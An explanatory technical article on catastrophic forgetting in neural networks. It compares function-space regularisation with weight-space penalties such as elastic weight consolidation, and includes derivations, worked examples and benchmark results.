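# Function-space regularisation against catastrophic forgetting: holding a network's predictions fixed instead of its weights

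## Sequential training, forgetting and predictive distributions

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on new ones. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights or parameters (written together as θ). Training changes them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. This works well when all the data are available at once. When tasks arrive in sequence and the earlier data are no longer available, training on each task tends to undo what the network learned before. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. One remedy, function-space regularisation, adds a term to the loss that grows as the network's predictions on earlier inputs move away from what they were before training on the new task. The more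 common remedy penalises changes to the weights instead.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first reported catastrophic forgetting, in small networks. One of McCloskey and Cohen's networks learned the addition facts for the number one and then those for two. Accuracy on the ones fell to 1% and then, by fifteen trials, to zero, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

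### Why training on B changes the predictions on A

Suppose a network has trained on task A, reaching weights θ_A, and then trains on a new task B. Each gradient step on B moves the weights in the direction that lowers B's loss fastest, and that loss includes no term for A. Because both tasks share the weights, the network's outputs on A's inputs change as well. The same network can learn both tasks if their data are interleaved, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

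Forgetting can occur even in a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose task A is the single input (1, 1) with target 1, and training on A ends at w = (0.5, 0.5), which fits it exactly. Task B is the input (1, 0) with target 2, where the current output is 0.5. Gradient steps on B change only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and raise it to 2. The model now fits B exactly, but its output on A's input has risen from 1 to 2.5. If B's input had been (1, −1), the steps would have changed w₁ and w₂ by equal and opposite amounts, leaving the output on A's input at 1.

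For a real network the same calculation holds approximately. Write J(x) for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at x with respect to the weights, and r_B for the residual on B, the prediction minus the observed label. With a squared-error loss, one step of size η on B changes the output at an old input x_A by about −η J(x_A) J(x_B)ᵀ r_B. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, follow this through to the end of training on B:

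```
Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B
```

Here K_AB = J_A J_Bᵀ measures how much the outputs on A and on B depend on the same weights in the same way, K_BB is the same quantity among B's own inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving the weights. In the toy example, K_AB and K_BB are both 1, λ is 0 and r_B is −1.5, so the output on A rises by 1.5, as found above. The right-hand side can be computed before training on B begins. The formula is exact if only the network's last layer trains, and otherwise it is a local approximation. On two small image benchmarks, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99).

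This explains why there is interference but not why it is so severe. At the end of training on A, the loss on A is near a minimum and its slope is close to zero, so a small step in most directions does little harm. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the update for B, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions in which A's loss curves upward most steeply. They estimate that this alignment increases forgetting about a thousandfold, whereas random changes to the weights caused almost none. Hinton's guess is therefore roughly right for random updates, but updates for B are far from random. The alignment appeared even when A was image classification and B was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the low-rank weight matrices left by training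 on A, which concentrate both the sensitive directions of A and the gradients of B in the same small subspace. Their proof covers only deep linear networks; for ordinary networks the evidence is the measurements.

### Predictive distributions and the distance between them

To keep task A, a network has to keep its predictive distribution on A's inputs: the probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for a given input. In classification the network computes one raw score z_o (a logit) for each class o, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

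```
p(o | x) = exp(z_o) / Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

In regression, where the output is a number, the predictive distribution is usually a Gaussian with mean f(x) and variance σ². The variance represents noise uncertainty, the spread of outputs the model predicts even if f is correct.

The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an old and a new predictive distribution at the same input it is

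```
KL(old‖new) = Σ_o p_old(o | x) · log [ p_old(o | x) / p_new(o | x) ]
```

The KL divergence between a network's old and new predictive distributions is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a network that separates zeros from ones gives an image of a zero the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after further training gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(old‖new) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, with natural logarithms. The predicted class is still correct, so accuracy does not change. If the probabilities flip to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. For the milder change, averaging under the new distribution instead of the old gives KL(new‖old) ≈ 0.31.

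For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the divergence reduces to (f_old(x) − f_new(x))² / 2σ², so the same change in prediction gives a larger divergence when the noise is smaller. A shift of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 if σ is 1 and 12.5 if σ is 0.1.

### The two losses, and what each one needs to store

Both remedies add a term to the loss on the new task, L_B:

```
weight-space:    L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) (θ − θ_A)ᵀ S (θ − θ_A)
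function-space:  L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/M) Σ_m KL( p_old(· | x_m) ‖ p_θ(· | x_m) )
```

In the weight-space penalty, S is a matrix that encodes how much each weight matters to the old task. The identity matrix treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method of this kind, uses an estimate of the Fisher information. In the function-space penalty, x_1 to x_M are the anchor inputs, where training compares old and new predictions. How to choose them is a separate research question. Other distances can replace the divergence. For example, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, used the Euclidean distance between output vectors.

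The weight-space penalty requires storing the old weights and the matrix S, which takes two numbers per weight if S is diagonal. For a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, Benjamin and colleagues put the extra storage at 1,148,820 numbers, about as many as the pixels in 1,465 handwritten digits. (Doubling the network's 478,410 weights and biases gives about 957,000, which is the same order of magnitude.) The storage grows with the size of the network but does not depend on the amount of old data. It need not grow with the number of tasks either, because a sum of quadratic penalties is also quadratic.

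The function-space penalty needs the anchor inputs, plus either the old predictions on them or a copy of the old network to recompute those predictions. Benjamin and colleagues kept a total of 1,024 images, divided equally among the earlier tasks. This takes little memory by the standards of a large network, but strict continual learning forbids storing old examples, and privacy restrictions may make it impossible. Some methods avoid storing them by using the new task's inputs as anchors. Replay, which trains the network again on stored past examples with their true labels, needs a similar amount of memory. A function-space penalty instead holds the network to its own earlier predictions, including their errors and uncertainty.

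### Settings and benchmarks

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends heavily on what the network has to work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, and Split MNIST shows how they differ. Split MNIST divides MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each.

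- In the task-incremental setting the network receives the task's identity along with the image, and has only to choose between, say, 0 and 1.
- In the domain-incremental setting it receives no task identity, but the possible outputs are the same in every task. With Split MNIST the question might be whether the digit is even or odd.
- In the class-incremental setting it must choose among all ten digits without being told which task the image comes from. That includes telling 1 from 2, which never appeared together in training.

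A multi-head network has separate output units for each task and applies the softmax only over the relevant task's units, while a single-head network uses one set of output units for all tasks. Multi-head results look much better, so a forgetting figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of head was used.

The same comparison included networks that trained on the tasks in sequence with no protection, and networks that trained on all the tasks at once. Final test accuracy, averaged over tasks, was as follows (per cent):

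| Benchmark and training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, in sequence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Split MNIST, all at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100, in sequence | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Split CIFAR-100, all at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The class-incremental figure of 19.9% on Split MNIST is what one gets by classifying the last two digits perfectly and every other digit wrongly.

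CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with ten and a hundred classes. Split CIFAR-10 usually means five tasks of two classes. Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes in the table above, but other papers use twenty tasks of five. Results from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because set-ups differ in other ways too. For example, the CIFAR-100 networks in the table started with convolutional layers that had been trained on CIFAR-10 and were then kept frozen.

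Permuted MNIST is an older benchmark. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced elastic weight consolidation, used one random rearrangement of the pixels for each task and applied it to every image. Each task is as hard as the original for a fully connected network, and the ten output classes never change, so the benchmark is domain-incremental. It is now less popular because it is seen as too artificial. Unprotected training can also do fairly well on it. In a ten-task replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), published under the same title, elastic weight consolidation clearly beat unprotected training on the first task, but the two performed similarly overall.

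### Measuring forgetting

The usual measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They test the network on all T tasks after it finishes each one, and write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after training on task i.

Average accuracy is the mean of R(T, j) over all tasks, which is the mean of the final row of the results table. Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every task but the last, and it measures how much accuracy on a task has changed, on average, since the network finished learning it. If a network scores 98% on A after training on A, and then 20% on A and 97% on B after training on B, its average accuracy is 58.5% and its backward transfer is −78 points. Both numbers are necessary because a network that learns B perfectly and loses A entirely has the same average accuracy as one that keeps A and never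 learns B.

Forward transfer has two definitions in use. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the accuracy just after training on the task, minus that of a fresh network trained on the task alone. A method can therefore improve accuracy before training on a new task without improving it afterwards, or the reverse.

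Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object that penalties on predictions rule out positive backward transfer, because learning B cannot improve the network on A if the old predictions must stay as they are. This is true of a strict constraint at the anchor inputs. A finite penalty allows some change at the anchors, and predictions elsewhere are free to improve, but the penalty still pulls towards the old predictions rather than the correct ones.

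### The strength of the penalty

A network that keeps its old abilities has stability, and one that learns new tasks readily has plasticity. The strength λ in both losses sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 nothing protects A, and a larger λ protects A more but makes B harder to learn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a penalty with equal weight on every parameter slowed the loss of the first permuted task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. In the two-weight model, with S as the identity, λ = 1 gives weights (1.25, 0.5). The output is then 1.75 on A, where it should be 1, and 1.25 on B, where it should be 2. At λ = 9 the outputs are 1.15 and 0.65, which is close to right on A but hardly better on B than before training.

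The value of λ has no natural scale, so researchers search for a good one. Benjamin and colleagues settled on 1.3 for their function-space penalty. Loke and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10,000 for elastic weight consolidation, used 10,000 or 20,000 in their final runs, and reported that training sometimes diverged when λ was too high. Even with a well-chosen λ, better retention of the first task sometimes came with slightly worse learning of the later ones. Training length also affects this balance. When they used held-out data from all the tasks so far to decide when to stop training on each task, most tasks got only about two passes through their data, because more training on the new task was already worsening performance on the old ones.

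The steepness of the trade-off depends on the penalty as well as on λ. With an anchor at A's input (1, 1) in the two-weight model, the function-space loss has a minimum at w = (2, −1) for any positive λ. The output there is exactly 1 on A and exactly 2 on B. The identity-matrix penalty rules out this solution because both weights have moved a long way, but a matrix S that penalised only changes in the sum w₁ + w₂ would allow it. The example is favourable because a single anchor covers the whole of task A and the two tasks are compatible. If B instead required an output of 2 at the input (1, 1), no weights would fit both tasks, and λ would again determine how the error is divided between them.

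## How weight penalties approximate a penalty on predictions

If the matrix S in the weight-space penalty is the Fisher information, the penalty is approximately the average divergence between the old and new predictive distributions on past inputs. It therefore approximates a function-space penalty without storing any inputs. The approximation is only accurate for small changes to the weights, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the version in common use, adds a much coarser approximation to save memory.

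### From the divergence to the Fisher information

Write d = θ − θ_A for the change in the weights since the end of task A. At an input x, KL(old‖new) is the average of log p_A(o | x) − log p_θ(o | x) over outputs o drawn from the old distribution p_A. Only the second term depends on d. Its Taylor expansion around the old weights is

```
log p_θ(o | x) ≈ log p_A(o | x) + dᵀg + ½ dᵀHd
```

where g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, H is its matrix of second derivatives, and both depend on o and x. Substituting this into the divergence cancels log p_A and leaves

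```
KL(old‖new) ≈ −dᵀ Σ_o p_A g − ½ dᵀ (Σ_o p_A H) d
```

The first-order term is zero. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so p_A g is the gradient of the probability. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, a constant, so their gradients sum to zero. A quicker argument is that the divergence is never negative and equals zero at d = 0, so it has a minimum there and its slope must be zero.

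The second-order term simplifies in a similar way. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives H = (∇²p)/p − ggᵀ. Averaged under p_A, the part with ∇²p becomes the second derivative of 1, which is zero, and only −ggᵀ remains. Averaging over the past inputs as well gives

```
F = E_x Σ_o p_A(o | x) g gᵀ
E_x KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ dᵀ F d
```

This is the Fisher information, and the proof follows the one in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* by Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018). They point out that with two tasks, penalising this approximate divergence is the same as EWC. The order of the two distributions does not matter at this level of accuracy, since KL(new‖old) has the same second-order term.

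For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², F is E_x[JᵀJ]/σ², where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. For classification, F is E_x[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J], where J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is the vector of class probabilities. In each case, F depends on both how strongly the weights affect the raw outputs and how strongly those outputs affect the predictive distribution.

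### Elastic weight consolidation

F has one row and one column for every weight. For the network of 478,410 weights and biases in the storage comparison above, that is about 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

```
L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ_A,i)²
```

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. Besides permuted MNIST, they tested it on sequences of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the total over the ten games stayed below 1 because the network never remained able to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the network learned several games, but its total was lower than that of ten separately trained networks.

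They derived the penalty from Bayes' rule, not from the divergence. After both tasks, the posterior distribution over the weights satisfies

```
log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant
```

so everything that task A implies about the weights is in p(θ | D_A). The Laplace approximation replaces this distribution with a Gaussian centred on θ_A, whose inverse covariance is the curvature of −log p(θ | D_A) at that point. The curvature is approximately N_A F plus a term from the prior, where N_A is the number of examples in A. This replaces second derivatives at the observed labels with the Fisher information, a step that is safe when the model fits A well and doubtful when the model is misspecified. The Laplace argument also needs training on A to have reached a minimum, since otherwise −log p(θ | D_A) has a slope at θ_A. The derivation from the divergence does not, because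 its first-order term vanishes at any weights. EWC therefore makes sense as a penalty on changed predictions even if training on A stopped early.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that with three or more tasks this counts the early ones twice, because the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for A. Suppose a network has one weight θ, and tasks A, B and C have losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)². The best weight for all three is 1. Training on A gives 0, and training on B with the penalty for A gives 0.5. Penalties centred on both 0 and 0.5 then give 0.83 after C, which is too close to A's optimum. Huszár instead uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher matrices of all earlier tasks added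 together, which gives exactly 1 in this example. Huszár notes that tuning λ separately for each task can hide the bias, which may be why experiments had not revealed it.

### An example with two weights

The model f(x) = a·b·x is the simplest two-layer network, with one weight in each layer. Suppose the task is regression with unit noise, the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1, and the old weights are a = b = 1. The true average divergence after moving to new values of a and b is ½(ab − 1)². At the old weights, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are both x, so every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix F is 1. If a and b change by d_a and d_b, the full quadratic form is ½(d_a + d_b)² and the diagonal penalty is ½(d_a² + d_b²).

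| New weights (a, b) | True divergence | Full quadratic form | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Moving to (2, 0.5) does not change the function, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the diagonal penalty is 0.625. Dropping the off-diagonal entries contributes 0.5 of this, and the Taylor expansion contributes 0.125. Moving to (1.5, 1.5) more than doubles the slope, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.25. This is lower than the exact penalty on predictions, with 0.25 of the difference due to dropping the off-diagonal entries and 0.28 due to the Taylor expansion.

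The off-diagonal entries capture how an increase in a and a decrease in b cancel, while two increases reinforce each other. Without them, the penalty cannot depend on the signs of the changes. It is 0.25 for both (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), although the true divergence is 25 times larger in the second case. The Taylor expansion is inaccurate because it omits the product d_a·d_b from ab − 1 = d_a + d_b + d_a·d_b. The weights that leave the function unchanged lie on the curve ab = 1, which the full quadratic form replaces with its tangent line at (1, 1).

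The diagonal penalty is too large for the harmless move and too small for the harmful one, so no value of λ can correct both errors. The full quadratic form at least gives the harmful move the larger penalty.

### How much the diagonal loses in real networks

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports the overlap between the full Fisher matrix and two simpler substitutes, on a scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional. The overlap was about 0.09 for the diagonal and about 0.01 for the identity matrix, compared with 0.71 for both in the two-weight example. Forgetting of task A followed the same order. It was greatest with no curvature information, smaller with the diagonal and smallest with the full matrix.

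The full matrix is feasible only for small networks, so several methods keep part of its structure. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) treats each layer separately and approximates its block of F by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the activation function. For a layer of 100 × 100 weights, the two factors together have 20,000 entries, compared with 100 million in the full block.

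In a test on 50 permuted MNIST tasks learned in sequence, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units kept its average test accuracy above 90% with the Kronecker version of the penalty. That was almost as high as a network trained on all the tasks together, and clearly better than the diagonal versions. With the penalty strength λ set to 3, the Kronecker version did about as well on the first task as on the latest, but no value of λ gave the diagonal version a comparable balance. The natural value of λ in this formulation is 1, so a best value of 3 indicates that the approximation to the posterior is reasonable.

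Ritter and colleagues still assume that the layers are independent. In the two-weight example, a and b belong to different layers, so their method would drop the same off-diagonal entries as EWC and give the same 0.625 and 0.25. An alternative is to approximate F by the outer product of a vector with itself, which can link weights in different layers and would reproduce F exactly in this example. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and argues that the vector can be obtained from these models without extra computation.

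### Computing the Fisher information in practice

The definition of F averages over outputs drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. Many implementations use the observed labels instead, and the result has the name empirical Fisher. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways to compute the diagonal:

- The exact method takes the gradient of the log-probability of every class for every training example, squares it, and weights it by the predicted probability of that class.
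- A cheaper version does the same for 500 randomly chosen examples.
- The model-sampled method draws one label per example from the predictive distribution and squares the gradient for that label.
- The empirical Fisher squares the gradient for the observed label.
- The batched version adds up the observed-label gradients of a whole mini-batch before squaring them.

The batched version differs most from the definition because it adds gradients before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Two examples with gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight contribute 2 if their gradients are squared first and 0 if they are added first. The batched version is probably also the most used, since two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, implement it. Van de Ven attributes this to a limitation of PyTorch, whose batch operations return only the combined gradient.

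Van de Ven tested the five methods in the task-incremental setting, with 30 runs each and a separate search for the best λ for every method. On Split MNIST all of them reached about 99%, against 85.4% with no penalty, but the batched version needed a λ that was orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. On Split CIFAR-10 the results were as follows:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
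|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| Model-sampled labels | 83.8 | 817 |
| Observed labels | 83.3 | 817 |
| Observed labels, batched | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation on fewer examples over an approximate calculation on all of them. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 0.7 points, so the exact method's 1.6-point advantage is only modest evidence that it is better. The finding about λ is firmer, so a value of λ from one paper can be useless in another if the two compute F differently.

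Some methods avoid calculating F separately. Optimisers such as Adam already keep a running average of squared gradients, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses it in place of F. In three task-incremental set-ups, this did slightly better than the usual Fisher diagonal, and both did much better than treating all weights alike. Chaudhry and colleagues also averaged over training, partly to save a pass through the data and partly to avoid a problem at the end of training.

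### Why the penalty shrinks on confident predictions

In a two-class classifier with a single score z, the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p if the output is the first class and −p if it is the second. Averaging the squared derivatives under the model's own probabilities gives p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. An example that the network classifies with 99% confidence therefore adds about 1/25 as much to F as one with p = 0.5, if the weights have the same effect on z in both cases.

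The quadratic approximation is accurate for small changes in the logit z. At p = 0.99, a slight change in z hardly moves the probabilities. The approximation is badly wrong for large changes, because the divergence becomes steeper as confidence falls. If training on B moves an example from p = 0.99 to p = 0.5, z falls by 4.6. The true KL(old‖new) is 0.64, but the approximation gives 0.10.

The effect is far stronger with observed labels. If the first class is the correct label, the squared derivative is (1−p)², which shrinks by a factor of 2,500, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0001 at p = 0.99. The penalty for the same fall to p = 0.5 would then be 0.001.

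Chaudhry and colleagues justified using observed labels by arguing that a well-trained model's predictions approach the true labels, so the matrices computed from observed and model-sampled labels should behave alike. The matrices agree if the predictions are calibrated on the training data, meaning that about one in a hundred examples predicted with 99% confidence has the other label. A network that fits every training label breaks this condition. For an example it predicts with confidence p, the value from model-sampled labels is on average p/(1−p) times the value from the observed label, or 99 times at p = 0.99. Sampling labels removes this bias but can be noisy. At p = 0.99, a single sampled label gives 0.0001 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.98 in the other, so an estimate from a few hundred examples depends on the few draws that give 0.98.

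Early papers reported problems with using F to measure how much each weight matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise in directions that F marked as having no effect on the output should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as noise that was only scaled down for the weights F marked as important. They concluded that their method was overconfident that some weights did not matter. Chaudhry and colleagues noted that F approaches zero at a minimum of the loss, so the penalty then has little effect. They averaged F over training and added a score for how much each weight had contributed to lowering the loss. Adding the score raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.6% on MNIST and from 34.1% to 34.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with the averaged F alone and using the best λ tried for each.

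If F shrank by the same factor for every example, a larger λ would compensate exactly. But F shrinks more for examples the network fits well, so the penalty is dominated by poorly fitted examples and gives the well-fitted ones almost no protection.

### Two repairs from 2026

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes a repair called EWC-DR. Its only change is to reverse the sign of every logit when computing F. With two classes, this changes each example's weighting factor from (1−p)² to p², where p is the probability of the correct label. A correct prediction with p = 0.99 then has a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.0001, and a confident mistake has almost none. The new matrix no longer approximates the divergence, so this way of weighting examples is justified by how well it works.

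Liu and Chang tested it without stored examples in the class-incremental setting, where EWC has always done poorly. Final accuracies (per cent) after ten further tasks that followed a large first task of 50 classes, and after ten equal tasks, were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, large first task | CIFAR-100, equal tasks | ImageNet-Subset, large first task | ImageNet-Subset, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
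| EWC | 11.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 29.1 | 23.4 | 13.7 | 24.4 |
| EWC-DR | 44.9 | 29.4 | 58.9 | 35.0 |

Memory Aware Synapses is a variant that measures how much each weight affects the length of the logit vector, so its penalty does not shrink when the network is confident. Liu and Chang found that it also protects weights that affect large negative logits, even though those logits have almost no influence on the prediction. On a sequence of four vision-and-language tasks, EWC-DR raised average final accuracy from 43.0% to 52.6%.

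The improvements are very large, but the test setup may inflate them. When the first task is large, a method can score well by keeping the first 50 classes, even if it learns little afterwards, and the advantage of EWC-DR is smaller when tasks are of equal size. The experiments also used PyCIL, whose EWC implementation squares batched gradients, so the EWC baseline may be weaker than it needs to be.

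The second repair addresses a cause that is not specific to classification. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, writes the observed-label gradient for an example as g = Jᵀr, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For cross-entropy, r is the residual p − y, where y is the observed label written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class. Every term of the empirical Fisher therefore contains the squared size of r. The improved version divides it out:

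```
M = (1/N) Σ_n  g_n g_nᵀ / (r_nᵀ r_n + τ)
```

The constant τ, set to 1% of the median of rᵀr, prevents division by zero. The empirical Fisher penalises, to first order, the squared change in each old example's loss, while the improved matrix M penalises how far the output moves from the set of outputs with the same loss. For regression with a single output and τ = 0, M equals the average of JᵀJ, which is the true Fisher information for unit noise. In the two-weight example, if the labels lay exactly on y = x, the empirical Fisher would be zero and EWC would not protect the task. If the residuals were very small but nonzero and τ = 0, every entry of M would still be 1.

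Wiest chose λ on validation data and then ran each method once on the test data. The first benchmark was ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks of 20 classes each. The model was a pretrained vision transformer in which only small low-rank adapter matrices were trained. Over ten class orders, the improved version reached 66.2% and EWC with observed labels reached 64.2%, a paired difference of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). EWC with model-sampled labels reached 64.8%, training with no penalty 28.1%, and training on all tasks together 82.0%. On TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, the improved version (56.9%) and EWC (57.0%) did not differ measurably. Training with no penalty also reached 57.0%, so this test could not distinguish good penalties from bad ones.

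In a broader comparison, Wiest selected λ on the same scores that the tables report, so the figures are optimistic. EWC-DR did worse than ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R (56.9% against 59.8%) but much better on an image-segmentation benchmark (30.8% against 9.5%), where the improved version reached 46.8%. The effect of uneven weighting was clearest with mislabelled training data. When Wiest randomly changed a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels, accuracy on clean test images fell from 56.2% to 27.7% with EWC, from 59.3% to 46.0% with EWC-DR, and from 59.8% to 53.2% with the improved version. In a small network with 5% of its labels flipped, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the empirical Fisher's diagonal total, but only 5% of the total for M.

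On clean data, the choice of Fisher estimate made a difference of about two points in van de Ven's comparison and in Wiest's held-out test, the two image-classification comparisons that tuned λ separately for each method. The differences in Liu and Chang's tests were larger, at 20 to 50 points, but those tests used harder settings.

### Linearising the activations instead of the weights

The repairs to the Fisher information still use the Taylor expansion. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, replaced it with the linearised activation function trick (LAFTR). LAFTR keeps each layer's weights exact and linearises only the activation functions, around their values in the old network, rather than linearising the network in its weights.

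Let layer l of the old network receive h_(l−1), compute s_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l, and pass on h_l = φ(s_l), where φ is the activation function. Write W′_l for the new weights and Δ for the difference between the new and old networks. The change in the output then follows layer by layer, starting from Δh_0 = 0:

```
Δs_l = ΔW_l h_(l−1) + W′_l Δh_(l−1) + Δb_l
Δh_l = φ′(s_l) ⊙ Δs_l
```

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The first line is exact. It multiplies the change from the previous layer by the new weights, so it includes products of changes in different layers, which the Taylor expansion in the weights omits. For a network without activation functions, the whole calculation is exact. In the two-weight example it gives Δf = (b − 1)x + b(a − 1)x = (ab − 1)x, and so the true divergences of 0 and 0.78.

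The second line is an approximation. For the common activation function ReLU, φ(s) = max(s, 0), the derivative is 1 if the unit was active in the old network and 0 if it was not. Using this derivative assumes that each unit stays active or inactive as it was in the old network. If a unit's input rises from −0.1 to 2, its output rises by 2, but the formula gives a change of 0.

Evaluated in this way, LAFTR still needs past inputs. To avoid storing any, Dhawan and colleagues summarise the old data by the mean and covariance of the inputs and, for every ReLU unit, the fraction μ of training inputs on which it was active. They call the result a Bernoulli gated linear network (BGLN). In the stochastic version, each training step draws an artificial input from a Gaussian with the stored mean and covariance, switches each unit on with probability μ, and computes ½‖Δz‖² from the formulas above, where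 Δz is the change in the final output. The deterministic version works with averages, since

```
E[½‖Δz‖²] = ½‖E[Δz]‖² + ½ tr Cov(Δz)
```

and it can propagate means and covariances through the layers, multiplying by μ at each activation:

```
E[Δs_l] = ΔW_l E[h_(l−1)] + W′_l E[Δh_(l−1)] + E[Δb_l]
E[Δh_l] = μ_l ⊙ E[Δs_l]
```

The deterministic version ignores the covariance between h and Δh, so it is not exact even for linear networks. If x has mean zero in the two-weight example, this version gives 0.25 and 0.41 instead of the correct 0 and 0.78. The stochastic version does not have this error.

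The methods reached the following average accuracies (per cent) in continual learning. Of the three benchmarks, all but permuted MNIST used task-specific output layers. Split CIFAR-100 here means CIFAR-10 followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.1 | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Kronecker factors (Ritter and colleagues) | 80.6 | 95.7 | 72.6 |
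| BGLN, stochastic | 99.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| BGLN, stochastic, separate statistics per class | 99.8 | 97.0 | 77.8 |
| Linearised weights, with stored examples | 99.5 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| LAFTR, with stored examples | – | – | 78.3 |

The two BGLN figures for Split CIFAR-100 use the Euclidean distance between softmax outputs. With the KL divergence they fall to 72.4 and 74.0.

The comparison with EWC on Split MNIST is unfair. Van de Ven's networks reached 85.4% on that benchmark with no protection and about 99% with every version of EWC, so the 63.1% reported for EWC reflects a poor baseline. The Split CIFAR-100 results are more useful. Linearising the weights while keeping the interactions between them gave 77.6%, six points more than EWC, and LAFTR added less than one point. Most of EWC's deficit seems to come from the diagonal approximation, not the Taylor expansion, although the methods also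 differ in what they store.

Dhawan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the exact second-order expansion can do badly. In a regression with one input and two tasks in sequence, a network trained with a penalty based on exact linearisation of the weights forgot the first task, as did one trained with EWC, while one trained with BGLN retained it. They also compared estimated and true distances between pairs of trained networks. On Split CIFAR-100, the rank correlation with the true distance was 0.96 for BGLN and 0.86 for linearised weights, both given the same stored examples, and the advantage of activation linearisation grew with the depth of the network. Linearised weights still did well on the benchmarks themselves, possibly because a strong penalty keeps the weights close enough to their old values for the expansion to hold.

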